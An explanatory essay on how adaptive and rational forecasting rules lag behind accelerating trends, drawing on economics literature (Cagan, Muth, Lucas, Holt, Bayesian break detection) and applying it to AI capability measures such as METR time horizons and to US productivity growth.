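# Adaptive versus rational updating in forecasts of accelerating technological trends

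## What it means for a forecast to lag

Adaptive updating and rational updating are two accounts of how people change their forecasts when new figures arrive. An adaptive forecaster moves each forecast by a fixed share of the latest error and uses only the series' own past. A rational forecaster makes the best use of everything known at the time. Economists developed both ideas in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly to describe how people expect prices to change. The two are hardest to tell apart when a trend speeds up, because both forecasts may be too low for a while.

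Suppose a quantity has doubled every seven months for years, then starts doubling every four months when it reaches 100. A forecaster who has not noticed the change, or does not yet believe in it, keeps extrapolating the old pace. She predicts that the quantity will be 328 a year after the change, but it reaches 800.

### Errors, revisions and acceleration

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Here the error is 472. When a quantity grows exponentially, the same mistake about its growth rate produces a larger difference every year, so errors are better measured in doublings. This means using a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same vertical distance. A series that grows at a constant rate is a straight line on that scale, and its slope is the growth rate. In the example, the slope rises from one seventh of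 a doubling per month to one quarter.

The error then depends on the forecast distance, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks:

| Forecast distance | Forecast at the old pace | Outcome | Error in doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 135 | 168 | 0.32 |
| 12 months | 328 | 800 | 1.29 |
| 24 months | 1,077 | 6,400 | 2.57 |

At three months the shortfall could pass for noise. At two years the outcome is almost six times the forecast.

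A revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same quantity at the same date. Six months after the break, the quantity stands at 283. If the forecaster extrapolates from there at the old pace, her forecast for the original target date rises from 328 to about 512. Measured in doublings, this removes half of her error, even though she hasn't changed her estimate of the growth rate. Upward revisions are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has recognised a faster trend. Mincer (1969), in *Models of Adaptive Forecasting*, distinguished such revisions from the change between a forecast for this period and a forecast for the next, where the target date also moves forward.

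Acceleration here means a rise in the growth rate. Exponential growth does not accelerate in this sense, however steep it looks on an ordinary chart, because its growth rate is constant. In a slope break, as in the example, the growth rate rises once and then stays at its new level. The growth rate may instead keep rising, so that the doubling time falls from seven months to six, then to five, and the line bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. The two cases are hard to tell apart with only a few observations after the change. A forecaster who corrects part of each error in her estimate of the growth rate gradually catches up after a slope break, but stays behind for as long as the growth rate keeps rising.

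Many of the trends that people now try to forecast come from two measures of AI capability. The research organisation METR estimates one of them, a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work by itself. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

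The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale and gives more credit for success on harder ones. Its absolute values are arbitrary, but a steeper slope means faster progress. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gain roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a change of pace similar to the one in the example. The time horizon doubles about every seven months when the trend is fitted to 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days when the fit starts in 2023.

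### Adaptive and rational expectations

Phillip Cagan needed a theory of expectations because he had no data on them. In 1951 he was studying hyperinflations with Milton Friedman. How much money people hold during a hyperinflation depends on how fast they expect prices to rise, and nobody had recorded that. Cagan (2000), in *Phillips' adaptive expectations formula*, recalled that the solution came from the economist Bill Phillips, by way of Friedman: let the expected rate change in proportion to the gap between the actual rate and the expected one. Cagan's study came out in 1956, and the rule became known as adaptive expectations. Write F(t) for the forecast for period t and x(t) for the outcome. Then

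F(t+1) = F(t) + g × [x(t) − F(t)]

The term in brackets is the latest forecast error, and g is the gain, a number between 0 and 1. With a gain of 0.3, someone who expected inflation of 10% and then saw 20% will expect 13% next time. If the gain is 1, the next forecast equals the latest outcome, and if it is 0, the forecast never changes. *A Short History in Defence of Adaptive Learning* (Eusepi and Preston, 2023) substitutes the rule into itself repeatedly, which turns the forecast into a weighted average of all past outcomes. The latest outcome has weight g, the one before it g(1 − g), the one before that g(1 − g)², and so on.

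An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a forecast that averages past rates falls short when the rate keeps rising. The lecture handout *Adaptive Expectation and its weaknesses* uses the example of an inflation rate that rises every period. The forecast is never above the latest rate, and the next rate is higher still, so the forecast is too low every period. Anyone who kept a list of the errors could predict the sign of the next one. When inflation is falling, the forecast is too high instead. In a simulation in QuantEcon's *Monetarist Theory of Price Levels with Adaptive Expectations*, money growth slows gradually, and expected inflation stays above actual inflation throughout the transition.

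Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, objected that an economy does not generally waste information in this way. He proposed that people's expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. His reason was profit. If the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, someone who knew it could speculate on the difference, or sell forecasts, until the difference had gone. In a formula,

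F(t+1) = E[x(t+1) | Ω(t)]

Here Ω(t) is all the information available at time t, and E is the mean of the outcome's probability distribution given that information. The forecast error therefore has an expected value of zero, conditional on any part of Ω(t). Neither the last error nor any other figure the forecaster could have known helps to predict the next error. The formula sets a condition for forecasts to meet but does not specify how to make them. A rule that suited ever-rising inflation would go wrong if inflation began to move in cycles.

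Muth's paper had little influence for about a decade. Economists changed their minds largely because of Robert Lucas's work on economic policy, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Rational Expectations Have Transformed Macroeconomic Analysis and Our Understanding of Economic Policy* (1995) describes in announcing his Nobel prize. Governments had noticed that employment tended to be higher when inflation was higher, and some hoped to raise employment by allowing more inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps replied that the public would come to expect the inflation and that the extra jobs would then disappear. But they assumed adaptive expectations, which meant that a government could still keep employment up by letting inflation rise forever, because the public's expectations would always lag behind. In 1972 Lucas showed that this would not work if expectations are rational.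 In 1976 he added what economists call the Lucas critique. People change how they form expectations when policy changes, so a relation estimated under one policy, such as a gain, may not hold under the next.

Correcting only part of each forecast error can be rational. Muth showed that for some series the adaptive formula is the rational forecast, with a gain that depends on the mix of lasting and passing shocks. Cagan later used forward exchange rates from the German hyperinflation as a record of what people had expected, and his test favoured Phillips's adaptive rule.

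### Why a rational forecast can be too low

Muth said that his hypothesis did not imply that predictions are perfect or that everyone's are the same. Sargent, in *Rational Expectations*, gives the usual summary, which is that people often make errors but do not keep erring in the same direction. He is describing recurrent situations, in which people forecast the same price repeatedly and drop the rules that fail. A technological trend that speeds up once gives forecasters much less chance to learn which rules fail.

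Suppose the evidence supports a one in five chance that the doubling time of the quantity that stands at 100 has just fallen to four months. The quantity will double 3 times in the coming year if the pace has changed and 1.71 times if it has not, so the best forecast, in doublings, is 0.8 × 1.71 + 0.2 × 3, or about 1.97. This is 1.03 doublings too low if the pace has changed and 0.26 too high if it has not. Weighted by their probabilities, the two errors cancel, so nobody could have improved on the forecast, on average, with what was known. But people looking back from a world in which the pace did change see only the shortfall, and perhaps several more after it, as the forecaster's probability of a change rises from one in five towards certainty. Her errors in that world all run in the same direction, even though she could not have predicted them when she made the forecasts.

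Eusepi and Preston borrow the economist Benjamin Friedman's distinction between what information people have and how efficiently they use it. Friedman thought much of the argument over rational expectations came from confusing the two. A forecaster may know too little about a new trend and still reason perfectly well from what she knows.

Surveys of firms had found that reported expectations usually understate the changes that follow, which looks like sluggishness. Muth pointed out that rational forecasts would have the same property. An outcome is the sum of a rational forecast and a part that nobody could foresee, so outcomes vary more than forecasts do. A line fitted to a plot of forecasts against outcomes therefore has a slope equal to the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the outcomes, which is less than one. For the same reason, anyone who picks out technology series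 after the event because they grew surprisingly fast will find that even rational forecasts of them were too low on average.

A single run of low forecasts may therefore come from slow updating, from sensible caution about a change that was still in doubt, or from bad luck. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a forecast that shows how hard these causes are to separate in practice. On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and set her median at 24 hours. In February, ten months before the forecast's target date, METR estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her forecast was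 much too conservative.

Whether her median forecast of 24 hours lagged the trend depends on which models the trend is fitted to. On the task suite METR was using when she wrote, the fit to models since 2024 had a doubling time of 109 days, which would raise five hours to about 50 in a year. By that fit, her median looks too low. But the fit to models since 2023 had a doubling time of 165 days, which leads to about 23 hours, almost exactly her median. The longer window was the more cautious choice, and it was defensible because the shorter one contained so few models. The February figure also had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so part of the surprise may have been measurement noise.

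The measure can also mislead. METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Shorter tasks pose a different problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's figures without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. While models are in that range, their time horizon can double quickly with modest gains in ability. A forecaster who correctly expected ability to improve at a steady pace could therefore still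 publish time horizon forecasts that were too low.

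## How error-correcting forecasts fall behind a trend that speeds up

After an error, a forecaster can adjust her estimate of the series' current level, her estimate of its growth rate, or both. This choice determines whether her errors shrink to zero after a trend speeds up. In the formulas below, x(t) is the series in doublings, e(t) is the forecast error and g is again the gain.

### Correcting the level

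Suppose first that she applies Cagan's rule to the level of a series that grows by b doublings every period. From one period to the next the outcome rises by b, while her forecast rises by g × e(t). The error therefore follows

e(t+1) = (1 − g) × e(t) + b

and stops changing once g × e equals b. It settles at b/g and stays there for as long as the growth continues, so this forecaster lags even when the trend doesn't speed up. Patterson (1985), in *The development of expectations generating schemes which are asymptotically rational*, works out a case in which prices grow by 0.1 per period in natural logarithms and the gain is 0.5. The error settles at 0.2, which means that people always expect prices about 18% below the actual ones. Even with a gain of 1, the forecaster is one period's growth behind. If growth then rises from b to b + d, the lasting error rises by d/g.

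As Mincer showed, this rule also produces the same forecast for every future date. The error for a forecast h periods ahead is therefore b/g + (h − 1) × b. The series from the previous section, whose doubling time fell from seven months to four, grows by b = 0.75 doublings a quarter at its new pace. With quarterly updating and a gain of g = 0.25, the forecast for the next quarter ends up 3 doublings too low, a factor of eight, and the one-year forecast 5.25 doublings too low, a factor of 38.

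### Correcting the growth rate

Anyone who can see that the series has a trend can apply the same rule to its growth rate instead. Write r(t) for the latest growth, x(t) − x(t−1), and G(t) for the forecaster's estimate of it. Then

G(t+1) = G(t) + g × [r(t) − G(t)]

F(t+1) = x(t) + G(t+1)

She now starts each forecast from the latest figure, so her error for the next period is just her error about growth. When growth is constant, that error shrinks to zero. After a slope break of size d, the first error is d, and every correction removes a share g of what is left. After n corrections the error is

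d × (1 − g)ⁿ

The errors along the way add up to d/g. Patterson uses a total like this to measure how much error people accumulate while catching up with a trend.

In the example, growth rises from 12/7 to 3 doublings a year, so the break is 1.29 doublings a year. With quarterly updating and a gain of 0.25, the forecaster's estimate and her forecasts develop as follows:

| Quarters since the break | Estimated growth, doublings a year | One-year forecast too low by a factor of | Three-year forecast too low by a factor of |
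| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.71 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.59 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.87 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

After a year she has closed about two thirds of the gap. Her new one-year forecast is about 4,830 and the outcome is 6,400, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 1.3. The same error about growth makes her three-year forecast too low by a factor of 2.3, because the error, measured in doublings, grows in proportion to how far ahead she forecasts.

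A single surprise also moves her distant forecasts more than her near ones. If the latest figure is e doublings above her forecast, she raises her forecast for h periods ahead by e × (1 + g × h). With a gain of 0.25, a surprise of 0.1 doublings adds 0.125 doublings to the forecast for the next quarter and 0.4 to the forecast for three years ahead. Mincer considered this pattern plausible when current events change people's beliefs about future trends. Under the level rule, the surprise raises every forecast by g × e.

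The outcome is different if growth keeps rising, say by a every period. The forecaster then faces a new gap of size a before she has closed the last one, and her error about growth settles at a/g. Over longer distances she makes a second mistake, because she assumes that growth will stay where it is when in fact it will go on rising. Her total error at a distance of h periods is

h × a/g + a × h × (h − 1)/2

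Suppose quarterly growth rises by 0.025 doublings every quarter and the gain is again 0.25. The forecast for the next quarter is only 0.1 doublings too low, or about 7%, but the one-year forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 and the three-year forecast by a factor of 7. More than half of the three-year error (1.65 of 2.85 doublings) comes from assuming that the growth rate stays constant. Faster updating doesn't remove that part of the error, so even with a gain of 1, the three-year forecast would be too low by a factor of 3.9.

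### Holt's method

A forecaster who starts from the latest figure carries any measurement noise in it straight into her forecast. Charles Holt's method, which dates from 1957, reduces this problem by smoothing the level as well as the trend. It has two gains, α for the level and β for the trend. With L for the estimated level and T for the estimated growth per period,

F(t+1) = L(t) + T(t)

L(t) = F(t) + α × e(t)

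T(t) = T(t−1) + β × [L(t) − L(t−1) − T(t−1)]

The term in brackets is the unexpected part of the rise in the estimated level, which equals α × e(t). A surprise therefore changes the growth estimate by αβ × e(t). If growth rises by a every period, T can keep pace only when αβ × e equals a, so the error settles at

a/(αβ)

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 this is 8a, twice the lasting error of the growth-rate rule with a gain of 0.25.

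After a slope break of size d, the error grows before it dies out. With the same two gains, the first three errors are d, 1.38d and 1.39d. The error is still 0.99d after four corrections and falls to 0.23d after eight. The forecaster at first treats half of each surprise as noise in the level, while the series keeps growing faster than she expects. Her errors from the first year alone might suggest that she was not learning. Correcting only partially also makes her forecasts jump around less when the data are noisy, and the best gains depend on how noisy the data are.

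### Switching to another rule

A person whose errors all have the same sign has an obvious reason to change her method. The economist J. S. Flemming built this into a theory of expectations in 1976. According to Patterson, Flemming suggested that people who see a trend in prices will avoid constantly underpredicting them by applying the adaptive rule to their rate of change. By the same reasoning, if inflation itself keeps rising, people can start to extrapolate that rise.

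Patterson classifies rules by the kind of path they can follow without a lasting error. The level rule can follow a series that jumps once and then stays constant. The growth-rate rule and Holt's method can follow constant growth, and a rule that also extrapolates the change in growth can follow constant acceleration. Patterson thought this last kind of rule might suit part of the post-war period, perhaps with people switching to it at some point. If Flemming was right, the errors b/g and a/g last only until people give up the rule that produces them. In his theory, as Patterson reports it, Flemming doesn't specify how many failures that takes.

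Switching too early can also cause large errors. Suppose a forecaster has learned that quarterly growth rises by 0.025 doublings every quarter, and she extrapolates this exactly in a three-year forecast made just as the acceleration ends. Growth now stays constant, so her forecast is too high by 1.95 doublings, a factor of 3.9. If the acceleration had continued, a forecaster with a gain of 1 who assumed constant growth would have been too low by the same amount. Acceleration is also harder to estimate than the level or growth, because measurement noise affects it more. If each figure has an independent measurement error with variance v, the growth between two figures has noise with variance 2v, and the change in growth has noise with variance 6v. Errors in estimated acceleration also distort long-range forecasts the most.

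Some experimental evidence suggests that people change how they learn after large errors. Pei (2025), in *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?*, pooled 41,490 predictions by 801 students in 18 experiments in which people repeatedly forecast a price and earned money for accuracy. A constant gain was not the best description of behaviour in any of the experiments. The students adjusted their gain only when an error was larger than they had anticipated, and raised it if the previous error had the same sign. Others have explained such experiments with a model closer to Flemming's, in which people choose from a set of rules and tend to switch to whichever has had the smallest recent errors.

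A rising gain can shorten the lag considerably. If the forecaster in the doubling example raises her gain from 0.25 to 0.5 after two corrections, her one-year forecast after four quarters is too low by a factor of 1.13 instead of 1.33. But a slope break produces small errors at short distances, and these may not prompt her to raise her gain. Professional forecasters behaved differently from the students. For about a third of the economic variables in a survey of professionals, Pei found that they raised their gain whenever successive errors had the same sign, however small the errors. For 10 of 21 variables, the professionals' reactions contradicted the model that fitted the students, and Pei suggests that they may use more sophisticated methods.

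### How people extend a curve

Psychologists have also asked people to continue a series by eye. Most of these experiments use a curve whose shape never changes, so they show more about what people expect of a trend than about how people respond to a break in it.

If the figures 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975 keep growing at the same rate, the figure for 1980 is 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, use this example to explain a 1975 result by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. Most people in the 1975 study extrapolated as if the exponent were about 0.20 of its true size when they saw numbers, and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example, those shares imply answers of roughly 400 and 180. In one experiment that Teichman and Zamir (2022) cite from the 1975 work, 90% of participants gave less than half of the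 correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that showing people more of the curve did not help.

Researchers now call this exponential growth bias, and Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman applied the idea to household finance in 2009. It differs from adaptive lag because a person with this bias underestimates future values even when the growth rate has been constant for years, whereas someone who updates their estimate of the growth rate makes no lasting error in that case. The bias matters most for informal judgements, because a forecaster who fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale doesn't need to imagine the curve.

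The way a trend is presented makes a large difference to how well people forecast it. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht declining exponential series, with 30 seconds for each problem. Among those who predicted the value for 1980, the median student used between 0.54 and 0.65 of the exponent, and the best quarter answered about correctly. Many growth processes can be restated as declines. For example, a rise in petrol prices is also a fall in the number of litres a dollar buys. The same person might therefore forecast a technology better from its falling cost than from its rising output per dollar.

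During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists often cited the 1975 experiment to explain why people underestimated the virus. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the experiment as a case of flawed research, but later studies with other designs found an error in the same direction. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Caution about the future cannot explain this result, because the growth had already happened. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately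 but underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they answered by pointing to a position or giving a number.

In some experiments, people misforecast even straight-line trends. Their forecasts tend to be below the trend line when the series is rising and above it when the series is falling. Psychologists call this trend damping, and the traditional explanation is that people start from the last figure and adjust too little for the trend, much like a forecaster with a low gain. Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested that explanation in *Trend Damping* with three online experiments, in which participants saw 50 points on a graph and forecast the next eight.

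In one experiment, 299 people forecast from straight lines of different steepness, with a bonus for accuracy. If they simply adjusted too little, their forecasts should never have been steeper than the trend. But for the shallowest lines they were:

| True slope, pixels per period | Slope of forecasts, little noise | Slope of forecasts, more noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
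| 5.4 | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People pulled both extremes towards the middle, more strongly when the data were noisier. The pull also depended on the other lines they saw. When the series were noisy, people forecast a slope of 2.78 for a line with a slope of 3.0 if their other lines were mostly shallower, and 3.51 if their other lines were steeper. In another experiment, each person saw only one series, so other graphs could not have influenced them, but they still damped straight lines and curves that bent upward on an ordinary scale. Their forecasts were too steep for curves that were levelling off, although this last result depends on excluding people with outlying forecasts.

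Harvey and Reimers conclude that people combine the trend they are shown with what they know about trends in general. Growth in nature and society usually slows eventually as resources run short, so expecting slower growth than the recent pace is sensible. The same caution improves statistical forecasts. In a comparison on 1,001 real time series that Harvey and Reimers cite, exponential smoothing with a damped trend beat the version with a straight trend at longer forecast distances, and it did so again in a later comparison on 3,003 series.

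Damping a trend works on average over thousands of series, but it can still fail for years on one that has not begun to slow. A common method multiplies the growth rate by a factor slightly below 1 for each further period. Suppose the factor is 0.9 a quarter and the series in the doubling example keeps growing by 0.75 doublings a quarter. Even if the forecaster knows the current growth rate exactly, her three-year forecast will be 4.2 doublings too low, a factor of almost 18, because she expects growth to slow.

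Experience can change such beliefs. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, who showed people in Canada and Israel four years of exponentially rising food prices and asked for forecasts. Both groups underestimated future prices, but the Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, underestimated them by much less.

People can also react too strongly to recent figures. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) showed each participant 40 values of a randomly fluctuating series with no trend, then asked for forecasts over another 40 rounds. They compared the share of any departure from zero that would last into the next round, on average, with the share that people's forecasts implied. People forecast as if 85% would last when the true share was 60%, and as if 45% would last when it was zero. Their forecasts were about right only when every change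 was permanent. The overreaction was stronger when people forecast further ahead, and it also appeared among MIT students who understood this type of series.

A forecaster with this habit would mistake a lucky result for the start of a faster trend. Harvey and Reimers had found a similar error in earlier work, which they also attribute to experience, since in real series one high figure usually follows another. Afrouzi and colleagues think instead that the latest figure comes to mind most easily and that recalling older ones takes effort. As evidence, they found that people overreacted less when the screen showed a red line at zero, or when they had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before making a forecast.

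## When a slow response is the best response to the evidence

How much a forecaster should revise a forecast after a surprise depends on how much of the surprise will last. Muth solved this problem for one kind of series in 1960, a year before his paper on rational expectations. Milton Friedman had assumed that consumers use the adaptive rule to forecast their income, but his only argument for the rule was that it seemed plausible. Muth worked backwards from the rule to a series for which it gives the best forecast. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* derives his result with newer mathematics.

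### Muth's best gain

The series has a lasting part, m, which the forecaster never sees directly:

x(t) = m(t) + noise

m(t) = m(t−1) + lasting change

A lasting change shifts every later figure, while noise affects only one. Let w be the variance of the lasting changes, v the variance of the noise, and q the ratio w/v.

Just before a new figure arrives, the forecaster's estimate of m has an error with variance P. The figure will differ from her forecast partly because of that error and partly because of noise, so the surprise has variance P + v. On average, her own error accounts for a share P/(P + v) of the surprise, and this is the share she should build into her estimate:

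K = P/(P + v)

The correction reduces the variance of her error from P to (1 − K)P, and then the next lasting change adds w. After many periods the two effects balance, so KP = w. The formula for K also implies that P = Kv/(1 − K). Putting this into KP = w gives

K²/(1 − K) = q

If q is 0.1, then K² + 0.1K − 0.1 = 0 and K is about 0.27. The best forecast leaves out almost three quarters of every surprise. The gain for other values of q, and the time it takes to absorb a single lasting jump, are as follows:

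| q | Best gain K | Corrections until 90% of the jump is in the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 24 |
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 3 |

A forecaster who uses the gain K makes errors with no pattern, even though she adjusts her forecast by only part of each error. The part she leaves out is, on average, noise that will not persist. With a smaller gain, successive errors would tend to have the same sign, and with a larger gain, their signs would tend to alternate.

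A forecaster can estimate q, the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the noise, from the series' past. Pollock's *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)* expresses the change between two successive figures as the latest lasting change plus the new noise minus the old noise, so noise that raises one change lowers the next. If q is 0.1, successive changes have a correlation of about −0.48. Without noise, the correlation would be zero.

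The same reasoning applies to a growth rate that drifts. Each period's growth is then a noisy measure of the underlying rate, and the best rule moves the estimated rate by K times the surprise. The forecaster in the previous section who took more than a year to catch up with the faster doubling had a gain of 0.25. That is the best gain when q is about 0.083, so her lag need not have been a mistake. If the noise is in the measured level instead, the best rule is Holt's method with suitable gains.

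A constant gain is best when lasting changes are small and happen all the time. It suits slope breaks less well, because they are rare and large. For such breaks, the best response is to discount the first few surprises heavily and update the forecast quickly once they accumulate.

### Detecting a break

Suppose the old pace in the doubling example is 0.43 doublings a quarter and the new pace is 0.75, so the break, d, is 0.32. Each quarter's growth also varies by chance, with a standard deviation, s, of 0.32. The forecaster knows all these numbers and thinks there is a 5% chance that the new pace has just begun.

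Bayes's rule multiplies her odds of a break by the probability of the latest figure at the new pace, divided by its probability at the old pace. If the noise follows a bell curve and growth is r, this ratio is

exp[d × (r − 0.59)/s²]

where 0.59 is halfway between the two paces. First-quarter growth of 0.70 multiplies the odds by 1.41, which raises the probability from 5% to 7%. Eight quarters might go like this:

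| Quarter | Growth, doublings | Probability of a break | One-year forecast too low by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 5% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 7% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 24% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 13% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 28% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 43% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 44% | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 74% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 74% | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that the break is real and that random variation averages out after it. The eight growth figures average exactly 0.75, so the data aren't unusually misleading. Even so, the forecaster doesn't consider a break more likely than not until the seventh quarter.

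After a real break, each figure adds d²/(2s²) to the logarithm of the odds on average. The number of quarters she needs is therefore roughly

2 × (s/d)² × [ln(target odds) − ln(starting odds)]

| Starting probability | Noise s | Break d | Quarters to 50% | Quarters to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 6 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 9 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 24 | 41 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 24 | 41 |
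| 5% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

Doubling the noise or halving the break makes the delay four times as long. The starting probability matters less, because only its logarithm enters the formula.

A real forecaster doesn't know when a break might come. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of methods for spotting such changes, gives a version of Bayes's rule for a break that has the same small chance of arriving in every period. With a 2% chance each quarter, and no break before the first, the same eight figures give a 76% probability that a break has happened. The review also reports a theorem by Albert Shiryaev. If an observer raises the alarm when this probability crosses a threshold, no other method has a shorter average delay for the same risk of a false alarm. A forecaster can therefore react sooner on average only by accepting a higher risk of false alarms. She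 also has to consider more than the example's two known paces. When the new pace is unknown, one method in the review weighs many possible paces at once.

Six of the forecaster's eight one-quarter forecasts in the example were too low, but her errors cancel over all the histories that were possible at the time, as with the one-in-five chance in the first section. After the fourth quarter, for example, she expects growth of 0.52. Among every 100 histories that begin with the same four figures, that forecast is 0.23 too low in the 28 where the pace has changed and 0.09 too high in the other 72.

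Her probabilities balance in the same way. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the general rule that a Bayesian's expected later probability equals her present one, so her probabilities form a martingale. If she expected to become more confident, she should be more confident already. In the example, the first quarter's figure moves her probability from 5% to an average of 11% in histories with a break and 4.7% in those without. Weighted by how often each kind of history occurs, these two figures average 5%.

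### Learning that takes decades

The forecaster in the example knew how noisy the series was. In practice people have to learn this, and Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) argue in *Learning About the Long Run* that it can take a lifetime. Economists often test forecasts by checking whether the errors follow patterns that forecasters could have noticed. Professional forecasts fail many of these tests, and economists traditionally concluded that the forecasters were irrational. Farmer and colleagues point out that the tests also assume that forecasters know the true model of the series.

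Farmer and colleagues' main case is the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. From 1981 to 2019, the average four-quarter-ahead forecast in a survey of professionals was 0.7 percentage points too high. About 30% of one quarter's error also tended to carry over into the next. Farmer and colleagues simulated a rational forecaster to see whether she could have made such errors. She treats the interest rate as the sum of a lasting part that drifts, as in Muth's series, and deviations that fade. She doesn't know how much of the movement is lasting or how fast the rest fades, so she starts in 1951 with broad beliefs about both and updates them by Bayes's rule with each new figure.

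With suitable initial beliefs, including that the lasting share of the shocks is around 9%, the forecaster's predictions four quarters ahead are 0.5 points too high on average, and 36% of her one-quarter error carries over. History supports such a belief. Yields on British government perpetual bonds never rose above 6% between 1727 and 1951, even during the Napoleonic Wars. The long rise in US rates up to the early 1980s, and the long fall afterwards, had no precedent.

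Farmer and colleagues then simulated 500 artificial series whose true behavior they knew. Errors tended to repeat and forecasters revised too little when initial beliefs understated how long changes last, while errors tended to reverse and forecasters revised too much when beliefs overstated it. Both patterns disappeared on average when the values that forecasters initially considered most likely were the true ones. Forecasters who began by understating how long changes last were still well short of the truth after almost 70 years. One reason is that a persistent rise could reflect either a larger lasting part or deviations that fade more slowly, and the data rarely separate the two. People learn much faster about series whose movements are short-lived or follow a regular cycle.

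Starting with a more open mind, in the form of nearly flat initial beliefs, would not have helped the simulated forecaster much. In the interest rate case, flat beliefs gave almost the same accuracy as the beliefs that reproduced the errors, and both were about 3% more accurate than the professionals.

### How economists recognised the productivity acceleration

US labour productivity, or output per hour, is a real example of growth that sped up. It grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, by 1.5% in the 1970s and by nearly 3% again in the late 1990s. The standard deviation of annual growth roughly equalled the size of these shifts, so the noise was about as large as in the break example. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the estimates of long-run growth that economists published at the time.

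They compared these estimates with a rule that moves estimated growth by a fixed share of each year's surprise. They took its gain of 0.115 a year from earlier research that used data up to 1995. By Muth's formula, this gain is best when q is about 0.015. The estimates of annual growth, in per cent, were:

| Source, early in the year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
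| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Rule with gain 0.115 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Economists now date the acceleration to the mid-1990s, but the estimates changed little until 1999 and jumped in 2000, a delay of four or five years. The rule reproduces most of the path, including the dip in 1997. A gain of about 0.10 fits the survey best. A gain of 0.22 makes the estimates swing too much, with a rise of 1.7 points between 1995 and 2004, compared with about 1 point in the published estimates.

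Much of the delay came from the data. In January 1997, official figures put productivity growth at 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, which looked like a slowdown. By 2004, statisticians had revised these figures to 0.6% and 2.5%. In late 1999, a change in how they measured output also raised past growth rates, just before the estimates jumped. Judging the forecasters of 1997 by today's figures would mean blaming them for ignoring an acceleration that did not appear in the data they had.

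The close fit doesn't prove that economists used the best gain. As Edge and colleagues note, estimates of the gain are very imprecise, and one 90% confidence interval includes zero. Someone who used a gain of 0.10 out of habit would also have produced the same path as someone who had calculated it. But noise in the first published figures is a reason to use a lower gain than revised data suggest, so the economists' caution was at least defensible.

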